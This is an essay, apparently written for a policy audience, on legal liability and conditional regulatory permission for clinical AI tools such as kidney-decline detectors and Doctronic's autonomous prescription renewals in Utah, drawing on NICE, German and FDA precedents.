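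Someone should therefore read every flag, though it need not be the prescriber. How soon they should read it depends on the danger. A slow decline in kidney function can usually wait a few days, but a dangerously high potassium level needs attention the same day. If the practice has given its pharmacist five working days to read flags, a patient's lawyer will probably use that deadline as evidence of what the practice considered reasonable. That is no reason to avoid setting a deadline, because without one a court would have to decide what was reasonable after learning how badly things turned out.

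Suppose the detector issues a warning on 1 March that a woman's kidney function is falling, and nobody opens it. Her doctor keeps renewing her anti-inflammatory painkiller, and by November she has permanent kidney damage. The software's log shows when the warning arrived, and the practice would find its inaction very hard to defend.

Now suppose the pharmacist opened the flag on 4 March, arranged a repeat test, got a normal result and planned another test in three months. If the woman's kidneys fail anyway, the practice has a good defence, because care that turns out to be wrong isn't negligent if it was reasonable. If six out of seven flags are false, staff will dismiss most of them, usually correctly. A one-line reason in the record shows that they considered a flag before dismissing it, rather than ignoring it.

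The prescriber's share of the blame also depends on where the flag appeared. If it was on the screen when she renewed the painkiller, she should have dealt with it or asked someone else to. If it went to an inbox she couldn't open, whoever set up the system is mainly at fault.

A practice generally has no duty to use a detector that no trial has shown to help patients. If it doesn't have the staff to follow up the flags, switching the detector off is safer legally, and probably medically, than leaving the flags unread. The practice still has to work through the flags already raised, and staff need to resume any checks they stopped doing when the detector was introduced. A doctor who mutes the alerts without telling anyone is in a much worse position, because her colleagues may still be relying on them.

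This freedom may not last. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. The court held the tugs' owner liable even though most of the industry didn't supply radios either. If trials show that a cheap kidney detector prevents kidney failure, a practice without one could face a similar argument.

The law gives practices a bad incentive. An unread flag is evidence against them, so a cautious lawyer might advise against having a detector at all. It is better to reduce the risk by raising the detector's threshold until staff can handle every flag, because patients then keep some of the benefit.

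### A doctor signs a wrong draft

Suppose an AI calculates the 78-year-old woman's kidney function from an outdated weight and drafts a renewal for 20 mg of rivaroxaban. Her doctor signs it. The correct dose is 15 mg, and two months later she has a serious bleed.

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and caused their injury. The duty is obvious. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) notes that the doctor who signs the prescription is normally responsible for what follows.

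Whether the doctor fell below the standard of care may depend on what the screen showed. If it showed "72 kg" beside a date three years earlier, a careful doctor should have asked for a new weight. If it showed only a calculated clearance of 52.7, the mistake is easier to excuse, though the doctor could still have opened the record. The software's suggestion is not a defence by itself. Experiments in which reviewers missed errors might help the doctor show that a competent doctor could have missed this one, but a court could decide that competent doctors should know not to trust such drafts.

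Causation can be the hardest part. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4 in 100 women like her have a serious bleed each year on 20 mg, compared with 3 in 100 on 15 mg. Three of every four bleeds on the higher dose would then have happened anyway, so there is a 25% chance that the wrong dose caused hers. Civil courts usually ask whether the mistake *more likely than not* caused the injury. So she could lose even though everyone agrees the dose was wrong, unless other evidence, such as a very high level of the drug in her blood, strengthens the case that the dose caused the bleed.

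She could also sue the developer. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, and she could argue that the software was defective because a simple rule rejecting old weights would have prevented the error. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The question is largely settled in the European Union, where a new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The developer would argue that it sold a drafting aid to a professional whose job was to check the drafts. Drug companies make a similar argument when they have warned the doctor about a side effect and the doctor has not told the patient.

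The practice may be at fault too, particularly if it gave the doctor an hour to review 50 drafts. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence as well as its own. The practice's contract with the developer may determine who bears the final cost, and a small practice that accepted the developer's standard terms may find it has agreed to cover the developer's losses.

All of these arguments need evidence. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) points out that people often treat explainable AI as the main route to accountability, although laws and policies also determine how injured patients can obtain recourse. This woman would need a record of the weight the software used, when someone measured it, and how long the doctor had the draft open. A fluent explanation of why 20 mg was suitable would be of little use to her.

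### An AI renews alone

Suppose the same woman renews her rivaroxaban through Doctronic after the prior-review stage has ended. Utah's proposed safeguards for blood thinners should stop a 20 mg renewal based on an old weight, but suppose they fail. The AI sends the renewal to her pharmacy without a physician seeing it, and she has the same bleed.

Jaiswal and colleagues discussed responsibility for AI prescription renewals in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), they note that when a physician makes a mistake, there is a named clinician with a licence, a board and an insurer. When an AI renews a prescription, five parties share the responsibility: the company that built the AI, a doctor it hired to check earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms. Jaiswal and colleagues also write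 that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," and note that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

Each of the five has some protection.

| Party | Why it might be responsible | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | It designed and runs the AI, and accepted full responsibility for operating it | Arbitration and a limit on damages |
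| Physician | The renewal goes out in a Doctronic physician's name | Utah will not discipline someone who was only the named prescriber |
| State of Utah | It waived the rules that would have stopped the AI from prescribing | Doctronic must cover claims against the state's AI office and licensing division, and governments are often immune from suits over permits |
| Pharmacy | It dispensed the drug and knew an AI had renewed it | It may not have had her weight or blood results |
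| Patient | She supplied the information and accepted the terms | An honest mistake is not the same as a lie |

A doctor who reviewed the first 250 renewals probably owes no duty of care to a later patient whose request he never saw. But every renewal has a named prescriber, and under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, each renewal counts as the practice of medicine by that physician, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The patient can therefore argue that the named prescriber owed her a duty of care. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, however, the licensing division won't take action against him if he only lent his name and had no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

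So she may be able to sue a doctor whom the state has promised not to discipline. The two are consistent because compensation and discipline have different purposes, but the state's promise removes one of the main reasons a doctor might hesitate before lending his name. It also gives him a small incentive to stay uninvolved, since he loses this protection if he speaks to the patient. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to physicians as well as patients, Straight Arrow News reported. The named prescriber seems a good example of a physician exposed to those risks.

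If the physician never saw the request, any fault of his was probably in approving a bad protocol. Doctronic's terms say the AI authorises renewals "under that physician's protocol", much as a nurse may give vaccines under a doctor's standing order. A court could ask whether a reasonable doctor would have let any system renew rivaroxaban without a recent weight. That test would be sensible only if the physician had real power to change the protocol. If Doctronic's engineers wrote it and he just signed, most of the responsibility should move back to the company.

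Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility a doctor would, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Having several possible defendants can work against the patient. Utah generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If Doctronic is 60% at fault, the physician 25% and the pharmacy 15%, the patient has to prove and collect each share separately. She may also need two proceedings, because she agreed to arbitrate with Doctronic but has no such agreement with the pharmacy. In each proceeding, the defendant can blame anyone who isn't a party to it.

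### How Doctronic's terms changed

When the pilot began, Doctronic's terms of service made the patient's position much worse. In March 2026, Mello raised concerns that the company disclaimed liability for harm caused by its products, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several changes in its memorandum of 6 May, reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising the kind of clinical judgment that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims.

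Doctronic rewrote its *Terms of Service*. A copy from late June, about seven weeks after the memorandum, already included the changes, and most of them remained in November.

| Subject | Original terms | What the state asked for | Terms for Utah renewals in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Delete the clause and don't replace it | No such clause |
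| Doctor–patient relationship | None | Stop denying one for renewals | One exists with the named physician |
| Limit on damages | $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater | Lift it for renewals | The limits of the relevant insurance |
| Arbitration | Required | No request | Still required, unless the patient opts out within 30 days |

Some accounts of the pilot have been out of date. Jaiswal and colleagues' article appeared about two months after the June copy, but Nonalgorithmic reports that it describes terms that deny a doctor–patient relationship, which the terms no longer did for renewals. Doctronic adds to the confusion by still stating in its website footer that it "does not practice medicine". The company could reconcile this with its renewal terms by arguing that its physicians practise medicine and it only supplies the technology.

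The new terms are an improvement. If a court had enforced the old limit, a patient with a $200,000 hospital bill would have had almost no reason to bring a claim, though American courts often refuse to enforce advance waivers of liability for medical negligence. The November version also makes clear that patients don't have to cover Doctronic's costs when a claim arises from errors in the renewal process or negligent design, unless they knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information. A patient who forgets to mention her ibuprofen should be safe, but one who hides a recent stomach ulcer to get her refill might not be.

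The first of two remaining weaknesses is that the new limit on damages depends on Doctronic's insurance, and the terms don't give the amount. The limit applies to Doctronic's "aggregate" liability for such claims, which could mean the total for all patients. A total limit matters more for software than for a doctor, because a single software fault can injure many people before anyone notices. If the insurance covered $3 million in total and the same weight error injured 30 patients, an average of $100,000 would be available for each. These figures are invented, but the state could ask Doctronic for the real amount of its insurance and publish it.

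The other is arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. Patients also can't join together in one claim. They can opt out of arbitration only by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. A renewal can last 90 days, so the deadline may pass before the drug has done any harm. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and patients can still use a small claims court. But arbitration usually takes place in private, which could hide the kind of problems Utah is running the pilot partly to find. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to report any complaint or harm it becomes aware of, and to list legal action against it in a final report, but the public may still never see the evidence.

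Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, which the company calls the first of its kind and Becker's Hospital Review described as holding the AI to the same standard as a physician. Insurance makes it more likely that money will be available to compensate an injured patient, and it gives the insurer a good reason to examine the AI's record closely. But insurance normally pays only when the policyholder is liable, so the patient still has to establish who was at fault.

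### The pharmacist's duty to question a prescription

Pharmacists have their own duty to check a prescription, whoever issued it. Before dispensing, they are supposed to look for wrong doses, dangerous interactions, duplicate drugs and allergies, and to contact the prescriber if something looks wrong. American lawyers often speak of a pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility", which in federal law concerns controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctronic can't renew those drugs, but the wider professional duty covers every prescription.

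Quarles asks how a pharmacist's responsibility applies when an AI makes the renewal decision. The duty probably doesn't change, but it becomes more important, because the pharmacist may be the first person to look at the prescription. The pharmacist can see from Doctronic's label that an AI renewed it.

The pharmacist can catch only some errors. If the woman on rivaroxaban also collects a prescribed anti-inflammatory painkiller from the same pharmacy, the computer should warn of the interaction. But the pharmacist has no reason to know that she has lost 12 kg. Blaming him for missing that would be unfair and would do little to protect the next patient.

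The label could increase the pharmacy's legal risk. It puts the pharmacist on notice that a doctor may not have looked at the prescription, so an injured patient could argue that the pharmacist should have asked more questions. Asking them takes time, and the $4 fee goes to Doctronic, not the pharmacy. If a pharmacy receives 30 AI renewals in a day and spends an extra three minutes on each, it loses an hour and a half.

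Refusing to dispense can also be dangerous, because someone who suddenly stops taking a blood thinner may have a stroke. The better response to a doubtful renewal is often to call the physician at once and, where the law allows, give the patient a few days' supply in the meantime.

### Should the clinician answer for everything?

The simplest rule would hold the prescriber responsible for every prescription, whatever the software did. This is close to the position of the Federation of State Medical Boards. An injured patient would know whom to sue, and the prescriber would have a strong reason to reject tools she doesn't trust.

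The prescriber may have little control over the risk. Her employer often chooses the software, the developer can change it overnight, and reviewers miss many errors even when they try to catch them. A rule that puts all the liability on her also weakens the developer's reason to fix a fault, though the developer could fix it for every patient at once. When an AI renews prescriptions alone, her responsibility under such a rule becomes almost nominal, because no doctor could meaningfully answer for thousands of decisions she never saw. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients by handing routine work to the AI.

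Defenders of holding the doctor liable can reply that she need not bear the final cost. She or her insurer could pay the patient quickly, then recover a share from the developer. Insurers have the expertise to pursue a software company because they handle many claims, and they could also refuse to cover doctors who use bad tools. This works reasonably well for drafts if the doctor has time to review them, can see the source data and is free to reject them. It fails if the developer's contract blocks recovery, and such contracts are common enough that practices should check before they buy.

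### Should the developer answer in proportion to its control?

Under this approach, a developer's liability would grow with the AI's authority. A company whose software only displays an interaction warning would usually pay little. It would pay more if the software fills in a default dose, and most of the damages if the software issues the prescription alone. The American Medical Association's AI policy, first adopted in 2019, similarly holds that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and should accept it, with suitable insurance. The argument about incentives is sound even though the association represents doctors, who would gain from this rule.

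The most serious objection is that it is hard to prove how much control each party had. The developer holds the logs, the doctor remembers events differently, and an injured patient may need several expert witnesses to establish who was at fault. She could spend years paying legal costs while two insurers argue. High liability might also drive out small companies, including careful ones, and leave patients without a useful service.

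A legislature could spare the patient most of that argument by letting her recover everything from either the clinic or the developer, who would then divide the cost between them. For an AI that acts alone, it could make the company pay first, without proof of negligence. Companies should be able to bear the cost if their tools are as safe as they claim. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Oskowitz told Politico that Doctronic's AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A company that believes this should expect very few claims. If it can't afford the insurance, the insurer may have information about the risk that the company leaves out of its marketing.

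### Should the AI hold a licence?

Eric Bressman and colleagues want to treat clinical AI more like a clinician. According to TechTarget, Bressman argued in *Health Affairs* that medicine needs common standards for when an AI is ready to practise. He compares today to the early 20th century, before medical schools and boards had agreed on national standards for training doctors. He told the Associated Press that Utah has already, in effect, given "something that is not human a medical license".

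A licence could work much like a doctor's training. The AI would pass tests for a narrow task, practise under close supervision, gain independence as its record improved, and lose the licence if it became unsafe. Utah's stages already resemble this, but each pilot has its own standards. Licensing would continue after launch, which suits software that changes every month.

The analogy with a trainee doctor fails when a mistake has to be answered for. A trainee has a supervisor and an employer who can pay, and she may lose a career she spent ten years building, while software has no money or career to lose. If the law treated the AI as the practitioner, its developer might even try to avoid liability by arguing that the licensed practitioner made the error. Few medical boards could evaluate a language model, although they know how to judge doctors. In summarising its editorial on such proposals,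 JAMA Internal Medicine (2025) listed defining who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise as problems.

Supporters could answer that the licence should name a company as well as the AI. The company would have to carry minimum insurance, accept claims as if it employed the AI as a doctor, and reapply before a major update. Suspending the licence would also be more powerful than suspending a doctor's, because it would stop every copy of the AI at once and cut off the company's income from it. Boards could hire outside evaluators for the technical work.

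Under those conditions, licensing can coexist with developer liability, because the licence determines what the AI may do and the company pays when the AI does it badly. Licensing an AI without them would give it a doctor's authority but leave unclear who owes the patient a doctor's obligations.

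## Permission that depends on later evidence

Liability rules determine who pays when an unproven tool harms someone, but they don't produce the missing evidence. Conditional permission is one way to get it. A regulator or payer allows use of the tool for a fixed time, the company must provide specified evidence by a set date, and the permission lapses if it doesn't.

If permission lapses on a set date, a company must finish its study by then or lose its customers. It can profit from collecting evidence slowly if permission instead continues until someone proves the tool harmful or useless. Existing schemes usually name the evidence required and the date it is due, but many have weak provisions for ending permission if the evidence does not arrive.

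### NICE and the depression apps

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. In 2022 it launched early value assessment for promising products with little evidence, most of them digital. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE’s early value assessment*, explain that a committee can recommend a product for NHS use while the company collects more evidence, limit it to research, or reject it.

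Under NICE's *Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*, the company normally has three years for the research and must arrange its own funding. NICE checks progress after six months, after a year and then annually. It can withdraw a recommendation at any time, for example if the company stops taking part or its evidence won't answer the essential questions.

In May 2023, NICE's *Digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* recommended Deprexis, an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, on condition that more evidence followed within three years. It was one of three depression products to get this recommendation, according to pharmaphorum's *Digital depression, anxiety therapies backed for NHS use*. In January 2025 NICE removed Deprexis because it was no longer available in the UK. Beating the Blues, another of the three, had been removed a year earlier,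 when its company stopped trading. Both were removed for commercial reasons, before NICE had decided whether they worked well enough for routine use.

The three years ended in May 2026. A month later, NICE's page for this guidance still listed January 2025 as its last update. NICE's first early value guidance, *Guided self-help digital cognitive behavioural therapy for children and young people* (2023), had not been updated since September 2023. Reviews may be under way, since Lovell and colleagues expected the first ones in 2026. But the remaining depression recommendation did not lapse automatically when the three years ended.

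NICE, for example, says it will review its guidance on apps for back pain if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. A company that produces no evidence would not trigger such a review, so the annual checks have to catch the missing evidence.

Lovell and colleagues, whose university group carries out some of these assessments for NICE, worry that companies face no clear consequences for poor data except a greater risk of rejection later. They point out that drug companies have often failed to comply with similar agreements. They also found no agreed quality standards for the data. NICE has since made some progress on standards. Its 2026 *Evidence generation plan for digital self-help for eating disorders* has a section on minimum evidence standards.

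The gaps in the evidence are often basic. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues at NICE, reviews 27 evaluations the institute published up to 2026. Of these, 23 recommended at least one product for early or routine use, and 15 listed data on effectiveness as an essential gap. Many of the products were for mental health, but NICE is now turning to pattern detection. In July 2026 it issued the final scope for *Clinical decision support technologies for identifying possible cancer during primary care consultations* (2026), an early-use assessment of software for GPs.

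### Tying payment to data

A recommendation does little if nobody pays for the product, and Lovell and colleagues note that the NHS is not required to fund products with early recommendations. Local adoption can vary widely. In *Will the New National HealthTech Access Programme (NHAP) Improve Access*, Hill, Boland and Hewitt looked for three mental health products in England's 36 regional care boards. SilverCloud, the platform behind the third depression product, was available in all of them, but an online therapy for post-traumatic stress was available in only 8%. With so few sites, a company may struggle to collect enough data in three years.

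Contracts can also outlast the permission. If a care board signs a five-year contract for a product with a three-year recommendation, it may keep paying for two years after a negative decision. NICE (2025) advised buyers to allow for this when negotiating, in a manual it has since replaced.

Germany ties payment to evidence more directly. Since 2020, its public insurers have had to pay for health apps on a national list. An app can join provisionally for 12 months, extendable by up to 12 more, while its maker runs a study to show a benefit. M-sense, a migraine app, came off the list in 2022 after its maker failed to show one.

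In the United States, Medicare sometimes pays for a treatment only if hospitals submit data on each patient to a registry. Medicare imposed this condition on certain implanted heart defibrillators in 2005 and lifted it in 2018. The registry covered only people who had received a defibrillator, so its data alone could not show how similar patients would have fared without one. A payer that wants to know whether a prescribing tool helps should therefore pay for data on a comparison group as well as on the tool's users.

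### Accelerated approval of drugs

Drug regulation has the longest record of conditional permission. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit.

Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals, of which 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of these, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, in a few cases by more than five years. This count leaves out trials that finished late, so it probably understates how often delays occur.

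Withdrawing a drug can take years even after its confirmatory trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Results reported in 2019 from its confirmatory trial showed no benefit, but the company resisted withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. FDA can now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, companies must report progress about every six months, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The first change may be the most useful for AI tools, because a comparison group is easier to recruit before everyone has access to a tool, and a company that has already started its study has fewer excuses for delay.

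AI tools may need the kind of rules designed for cancer drugs, even if they seem harmless. Lovell and colleagues point out that a low-risk product with many users can carry as much total risk as a dangerous one with few. If a renewal tool seriously harms one in 10,000 of its two million users, it harms 200 people, as many as a drug that seriously harms one in 50 of its 10,000 patients.

### When the product changes during the study

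Unlike a drug, an AI tool may change several times during its trial. FDA addresses this through the predetermined change control plan. A company describes its planned changes when it first applies to sell a device, and if FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without a new application. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that FDA widened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general.

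Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan: the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For a kidney detector that the FDA regulates as a device, the plan might allow retraining on records from new hospitals. Each new version would have to find at least 80% of declining patients in a fixed test set, and do as well for patients over 75. If a version failed, the company could not release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to turn the detector into a program that prescribes, because that would be a new intended use.

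These plans work best when the company can describe a change in advance. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, argue that the plans are less suited to unexpected shifts in the behaviour of tools built on large general models. The plans also cover only devices that go through FDA review, which excludes exempt decision support and, so far, Doctronic's renewal service. A state or payer could put a similar plan in its own contract.

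Replacing the underlying language model deserves the strictest treatment, because it can change the tool's answers to every kind of question at once. Suppose the old model gets 40 of 2,000 test renewals wrong and the new one gets 30 wrong. The new model may have fixed 30 of the old errors and added 20 new ones. If most of the new errors involve blood thinners, the upgrade could make the service more dangerous despite making fewer errors overall.

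A sensible rule would treat a new model as a new product until tests show otherwise. The company would run the new model silently alongside the old one, and clinicians would examine every case where the two disagree and some where they agree, since both can be wrong. The new model would then start again with prior review, at least for high-risk drugs.

A company that rents its model may not control when the supplier withdraws the old version. Its contract should guarantee enough notice to run this comparison. Otherwise the company could have to choose between switching to an untested model and shutting down the service.

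### Drift

A tool can also get worse even if nobody changes it, because its patients or their records change. Yang and colleagues warn that this decline can be gradual, while conventional safety reporting is designed to detect distinct incidents. A doctor may report a wrong dose, but nobody is likely to report that a detector now misses 30% of declining patients instead of 20%.

In 2021, for example, American laboratories began adopting a formula for kidney function that no longer takes race into account. For the same blood sample, it gives a somewhat higher result than the old formula for most patients and a lower one for Black patients. If the switch adds four points to the result of the woman who is losing eight points a year, her results will show only half of that year's decline. A Black patient with stable kidneys might appear to have declined. The detector needs to recalculate old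 results with the new formula before comparing them with new ones.

A detector's success can also look like drift. If it has a positive predictive value of 14%, and doctors who act on its flags prevent half of the cases it correctly predicts, that value will seem to fall to 7%. A regulator who looked only at that figure might withdraw a tool that was working. To tell success from drift, a practice could hide a small random share of flags, if that is safe, or compare itself with practices that don't have the tool.

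### How a prescribing tool can distort drug safety studies

Researchers often judge a drug's safety by comparing people who take it with people who take something else. Dickinson, Teltsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Unseen Hand*, warn that prescribing tools could distort these comparisons by steering high-risk patients away from certain drugs. Several members of the team worked for drug companies, which have an interest in how regulators judge drug safety, but the mechanism is easy to demonstrate.

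Suppose two painkillers, A and B, are equally safe. Each year, 5% of high-risk patients and 1% of other patients have a serious bleed on either drug. At first, a fifth of the patients on each drug are high-risk. Then a popular tool starts steering high-risk patients from A to B.

| | High-risk patients before | Bleeds a year before | High-risk patients after | Bleeds a year after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
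| Drug A | 20% | 1.8% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Drug B | 20% | 1.8% | 35% | 2.4% |

Drug B now appears twice as dangerous as drug A, although neither drug has changed. Doctors have always matched drugs to patients, and researchers can adjust for this. But a tool used by thousands of doctors can shift prescribing suddenly, and researchers may not know which clinics had it or what it recommended. Dickinson and colleagues add that uptake of such tools will differ between health systems and places, and that web-based tools easily cross borders.

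Tools can also prevent evidence from accumulating. If software blocks a drug for everyone with poor kidney function, researchers will have little data on how such patients respond to it, and the block may remain even if it was too strict.

*The Unseen Hand* is an opinion paper and doesn't measure how often this happens. Regulators could reduce the problem cheaply by requiring each tool to record its version, its recommendation and whether the prescriber followed it. Researchers could then see when prescribing changed because of software. Having clinics adopt the tool in random order would also help them estimate its effects.

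### What a stopping rule needs

A usable stopping rule specifies a measure, a threshold, a person who decides and a plan for patients who rely on the tool. A promise to "monitor safety" is too vague to serve as one, because it leaves people to argue about what counts as unsafe after the results arrive. A practice can set its own switch-off triggers to deal with local faults, but a regulator's or payer's rule has to cover every site.

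These rules are illustrations.

| | Renewal service | Kidney detector |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Serious errors in random batches of 300 renewals, reviewed by outside physicians | Share of patients with declining kidneys whose medicines someone reviews within a month, with and without the tool |
| Threshold | Pause after three errors in a batch | End payment after two years unless the share is at least 10 percentage points higher with the tool |
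| Who decides | A named state official who did not set up the pilot | A named official at the payer |
| Patients | Physicians take over renewals, starting with blood thinners | Practices resolve open flags and return to scheduled blood tests |
| Missing evidence | No new patients after the deadline, and permission ends three months later | Payment ends at the deadline |

If the renewal service's true rate of serious errors is 0.2%, a batch of 300 will trigger a pause about 2% of the time. If the rate is 1%, a batch will trigger a pause 58% of the time, and the chance of a pause within two batches is 82%. A regulator that checks many batches should use sequential monitoring methods to set its threshold, to limit false alarms.

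The official should have to publish a reason for letting use of the tool continue, as well as for stopping it. Otherwise doing nothing is the easiest choice, especially for someone who publicly supported the tool.

Regulators may neglect the plan for patients because it seems less urgent than the threshold. Suppose 5,000 people get 90-day renewals from a service that closes. If their renewal dates are evenly spread, about 56 of them will need a new prescription each day. At five minutes each, these would take a clinician more than four and a half hours a day, and some of the patients may have no regular doctor. The regulator could require the company to set aside money for this work before launch. A promise to pay later may not be enough, because the company could go out of business, as the one behind Beating the Blues did.

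### Are tools ever withdrawn?

Sceptics argue that conditional permission is permanent in practice. Once a clinic has trained its staff and connected a tool to its records, removing it is expensive and unpopular. Lovell and colleagues note that the NHS probably can't recover these set-up costs and may have to pay more to remove a technology. They quote Buxton's law, an old rule that it is always too early to evaluate a technology until "it is suddenly too late".

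The cost of removal can even make the promised study pointless. Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of being worth £300,000 a year to the NHS and a 40% chance of costing it £200,000 a year. A study will show which is true when the tool has five years of use left. If the tool is bad, removing it then avoids a loss of £1 million. If removal costs £250,000, the NHS gains £750,000 by removing a bad tool, so the study is worth 40% of that, or £300,000. If removal costs £1 million or more, the study is worth nothing for this decision, because the NHS would gain nothing by removing even a bad tool.

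The record partly supports the sceptics. Deprexis, Beating the Blues and the back-pain app Kaia, which NICE removed in April 2026, were all dropped because they were no longer available. FDA took four years to remove Makena after its trial failed. But M-sense lost its place on the German list within about two years, and FDA has ended accelerated approval for a number of cancer uses, often because companies gave them up voluntarily after disappointing trials.

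Withdrawal is easier if the payer prepares for it at the start. The payer can limit the tool to a few sites until the evidence arrives, agree to contracts that last no longer than the permission, and require the supplier to pay for removal. Some sites should continue ordinary care, as a comparison and so that clinicians can return to it.

Permission should also end by default, as Utah's 12-month agreements do unless the state renews them. Officials then have to look at the evidence before renewing, whereas they could put off ordering a withdrawal. This won't help if renewal becomes a formality, so the agreement should state in advance what evidence renewal requires.

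A strict deadline can hurt patients when a study is late for innocent reasons, such as slow approval at one hospital. One extension would be reasonable if the company has already enrolled most of its patients and there is no sign of harm. During the extension, the service could keep its existing users but accept no new ones. This limit would give the company a reason to finish the study, and existing users would not lose a medicine because of an administrative delay.
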